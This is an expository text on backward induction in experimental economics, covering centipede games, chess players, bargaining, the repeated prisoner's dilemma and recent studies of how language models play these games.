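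Strong belief and belief in future rationality can also give different answers at a reporting stage. Take Landeo and Spier's offence under mild leniency, and suppose each offender gains 450. An offender who reports does so because they think the partner will report with a probability above two sevenths. But then the expected fine is above 488, and nobody would knowingly take part for 450. So a partner who agreed to the offence, and thought it might go ahead, must plan to stay silent. An offender who reasons this way also stays silent and pays an average fine of 360, for a net gain of 90.

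Under belief in future rationality, players infer nothing from each other's agreement to offend. Silence and reporting are then both rational, and reporting is the safer choice. Agreeing to an offence is deliberate, so strong belief seems the better assumption here. It implies that mild leniency deters no more offences than no leniency does when the gain is between 360 and about 489, because people who agree to offend for so little must expect each other to stay silent. Landeo and Spier found that 76% of offenders reported, but that figure does not test this prediction because it pools gains of up to 1,600.

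## How people and language models play when the last round is known

In the four-move centipede game, a player who cares only about money should pass if the chance that the other player will pass next is above one in seven. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, that chance was about one in four at the last move and higher at earlier moves. Most people did not follow backward induction, and anyone who did would have earned less on average.

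### The centipede game in the laboratory

McKelvey and Palfrey had 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College play for cash. Each student played about ten games in the same role, each time with a new partner. Three sessions used the four-move game, one used the same game with piles four times as large, and three used a six-move game. The table shows where the games ended.

| Game ended at | Four moves | Four moves, larger piles | Six moves |
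|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| Move 2 | 36% | 37% | 6% |
| Move 3 | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| Move 4 | 15% | 11% | 38% |
| Move 5 | – | – | 25% |
| Move 6 | – | – | 8% |
| Nobody took | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Larger piles doubled the share of first movers who took at once, but only to 15%. Engineering & Science reports that only one student took at every opportunity, and that nine passed at the fourth move. Later games in a session ended sooner, as people who had lost money by passing became quicker to take. According to EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics, Nagel and Tang found similar results in 1998.

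Of the players who reached each move of the ordinary four-move game, 38% took at move 2, 65% at move 3 and 76% at move 4. A first mover who passed and then took at move 3 could therefore expect

0.38 × $0.20 + 0.62 × $1.60 = $1.07,

compared with $0.40 from taking at once. The results are what we would see if students could not reason backwards. They are also what we would see if students reasoned perfectly well and guessed, correctly, that others would pass.

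### Altruists, mistakes and long shots

McKelvey and Palfrey's first explanation was a version of the reputation model. If about one player in twenty is an altruist who passes to benefit the other player, selfish players gain by imitating altruists for a while, and they take more often as the piles grow.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, tested whether altruism explains passing by using a game in which an altruist had no reason to pass. The two piles started equal and their total stayed constant. Each pass moved a quarter of one pile into the other, making the split less equal. Taking at once was therefore both the fairest outcome and the backward induction solution. According to *Engineering & Science*, more than half of the games still went past the first move, although they all ended early.

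The three researchers then turned to mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players sometimes choose the worse action, do so less often when it costs more, and allow for the mistakes of others. Georgalos (2019), in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games*, sets out the usual formula. If the mover expects to get G more from taking than from passing, the mover takes with probability

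1 / (1 + e^(−G/λ)),

where λ measures how noisy the choices are. If λ is close to zero, the player almost always picks the better action. If it is very large, the choice is a coin toss. The analyst still works from the last move to the first, but puts this probability in place of a certain choice. The next table does this for the four-move game with λ = $0.50, a value chosen only for illustration.

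| Move | Expected from taking | Expected from passing | Predicted share who take | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 96% | 76% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.02 | 76% | 65% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.05 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.99 | 24% | 7% |

In the model, Player 2 passes by mistake only 4% of the time at move 4. Player 1 still does better to take at move 3, but the decision is closer, so Player 1 passes by mistake 24% of the time. These errors are enough to make passing the better choice at moves 1 and 2, even if no player is generous. The model fits less well at the first and last moves. It predicts too much taking at move 1 and too little passing at move 4, where a quarter of the players gave up half their payoff. That looks to me more like generosity than error.

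Georgalos suggests that players may also give small probabilities too much weight. In the weighting curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 6% chance counts about as much as a one in seven chance should. A player with that curve who values money in proportion to its amount would pass even if the other player had a 94% chance of taking next. Georgalos compared five models on centipede data, testing how well each predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Quantal response with this weighting and a curved value function for money did better than models of altruism or limited reasoning. But a systematic review by Eva Krockow and colleagues concluded in 2016 that concern for others was the most powerful explanation. All of these models predict that taking becomes more common as the game goes on, so a good fit to centipede data is only weak evidence for any one of them.

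### Chess players

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players, who are practised at reasoning backwards, play the centipede game. Of those who moved first, 69% stopped at once, as backward induction predicts, including all 26 Grandmasters (chess's highest title). In a laboratory follow-up, students came closer to the solution when they knew they were facing chess players, and chess players stopped less often against students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on both a player's own rationality and the player's opinion of the opponent's rationality.

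Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the field experiment at two American tournaments and got the opposite result. They recruited 206 players and put the two members of each pair in separate rooms. Their six-move game began with piles of $4 and $1 and paid $256 and $64 if both players always passed. Only 3.9% of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, instead of the $4 they would have earned by stopping. Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, which cost them $64.

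Levitt and colleagues closely copied the earlier field design, and nobody has convincingly explained why the results differed. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing on a draw or splitting the prize money in advance. One Grandmaster, who guessed he was facing another chess player, said he would have stopped against an enemy but trusted this opponent as a friend. His game went to the last move. If such customs differed between the two groups, equally skilled players could produce either result.

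### How many steps people take

Levitt and colleagues also had the chess players play a game in which trust doesn't matter. In the "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total from 91 to 99. For the same reason, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on back to 10, which the second player can always reach. If players may add up to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can win by starting with 1.

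Tournament chess players took turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reached 100 won. When they could add 1 to 9, 57% of pairs found the winning path at 10. When they could add 1 to 10, only 13% of first movers started with 1, the winning move. The second version needs the same reasoning, but its winning totals are not round numbers. In that version, about three quarters of the players who had a chance to reach 89 took it, but only about one in five of those who could have reached 78, one step further back, did so.

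Skill in the race had little to do with behaviour in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistake in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Over the whole game they stopped at only 17% of their opportunities, much like the players who had solved neither race before the last step. So passing does not show that someone cannot reason backwards. The race is a narrower test, though, because players only have to plan their own moves, whereas the centipede game requires predicting what somebody else will choose.

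Bargaining games with shrinking stakes allow a more direct comparison of the two explanations. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Eric Johnson and colleagues (2002) had two people bargain over $5. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the amount fell to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player rejected that offer, the amount fell to $1.25 and the first player made the final offer. In the last round, the first player can keep nearly all of the $1.25. The second player must therefore offer $1.25 in round two and keep the other $1.25. So the first player should offer about $1.25 in round one and keep $3.75.

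People offered $2.11 on average. Johnson and colleagues then replaced the opponent with a computer program and told the players that it would follow the backward induction solution. Players now had no reason to be fair and no doubt about how the opponent would play, but the average offer only fell to $1.84. After a short lesson in backward induction, it fell to $1.22. Most of the gap between the original offers and the backward induction solution therefore came from players failing to work the game out.

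The screen hid the amount at stake in each round until the player opened a box with the mouse, so the experimenters could see which amounts players looked at and for how long. Most players did not look at the last amount first, as backward induction requires, or look at it for long enough, until somebody taught them to. Elena Katok, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas also concluded in 2002, after testing mechanisms designed to reveal hidden information, that people take only a few steps of backward induction.

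### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike in the centipede game, where a player can stop only once, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can defect, make up and defect again. Early experiments seemed to contradict each other about what these players learn. In 1986 Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. The average round in which players intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In 1993 James Andreoni and John Miller found the reverse. Over 20 games of ten rounds, the average first defection went from before round 2 to after round 5.

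Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments and then ran their own at New York University. Students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the students always knew which. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" versions, a lone defector got 63 and the partner 22. In the "difficult" versions, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

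To compare such games, Embrey and colleagues ask how likely a partner must be to follow the grim strategy, as opposed to always defecting, before it pays to follow the grim strategy oneself. Let g be the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured in units of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a game of H rounds, the required probability is

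l / ((H − 1) + l − g).

In the easy game, the unit is 51 − 39 = 12, so g is 12/12 = 1 and l is 17/12, or about 1.42. With eight rounds, the required probability is 1.42/7.42, or 19%. The table gives this probability for all four versions, next to what the students did.

| | Difficult, 4 rounds | Difficult, 8 rounds | Easy, 4 rounds | Easy, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required probability | 100% | 41% | 41% | 19% |
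| First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | 29% | 49% | 49% | 80% |
| First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | 20% | 57% | 45% | 88% |
| Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

A longer game makes cooperation more attractive mainly because there are more rounds in which to profit from it. Researchers had often assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they get lost in the extra steps of the induction, but the two middle columns are evidence against this. The required probability is the same in both games although one is twice as long, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly.

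With experience, students in every version came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates up to a chosen round as long as the partner does, and then defects for good. In the easy eight-round game, 57% of play fitted this description in the first game and 89% in the last. Backward induction can then proceed one game at a time, because the best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, and the best reply to that is to defect from round 5.

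Cooperation unravelled slowly. Among pairs in the easy eight-round game who both cooperated in the first round, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by about one round every ten games. Meanwhile, first-round cooperation was still rising. Beginners often defected early and then tried to restore cooperation, and as they gave up this habit, their first defection came later. Over the whole experiment these changes cancelled out, and the average first defection stayed at round 5.3. This explains how earlier studies could disagree. Andreoni and Miller's average mostly reflected people learning to cooperate at the start, although cooperation was also unravelling in the last rounds of their experiment.

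To see whether cooperation would eventually disappear, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, it survived in the early rounds even after a thousand games, though it was still falling. When the simulated students from that version played with the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs, rather than differences between the students, had sustained it.

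A 2017 study by Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier as the study went on, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a good deal of money. I put more weight on this result than on the simulations, which relied on guesses about behaviour nobody had yet seen.

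The players' reasons are harder to establish than their choices. Andreoni and Miller told some students that they had an even chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and these students cooperated the most, as the reputation model predicts. But in 2015 Caleb Cox and colleagues let first movers in a sequential version see how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed the doubt about partners that the reputation model depends on, yet cooperation rose. John Kagel and Peter McGee recorded the discussions of two-person teams. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and then defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. Players who think only one step ahead would produce the slow unravelling that Embrey and colleagues found.

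### Language models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt stated the number of rounds, and the models played each other and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. In the ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, in more than 54% of ninth rounds, and in none of the last, so it recognised the last round but did not carry the induction back to earlier rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, which is close to the backward induction solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still did so in about 57% of last rounds, where defecting is dominant. Affonso suggests that the Claude models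 value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be applying backward induction.

Comparing play with the backward induction solution means little if the players do not know when the game ends. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for models' cooperation in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. The revised version withdrew it because the prompts had shown the current round but never the total number of rounds. The models had cooperated in roughly nine rounds out of ten right up to round 15, which can be an equilibrium when the last round is unknown.

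These results are a poor guide to newer models. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8% to 57%. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the GPT-5.4 family, on a six-move centipede game with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended in an equal split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third move on. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B took at almost every move, as backward induction prescribes. But both did badly on a test of the rules, so their choices are weak evidence that they had worked the game out.
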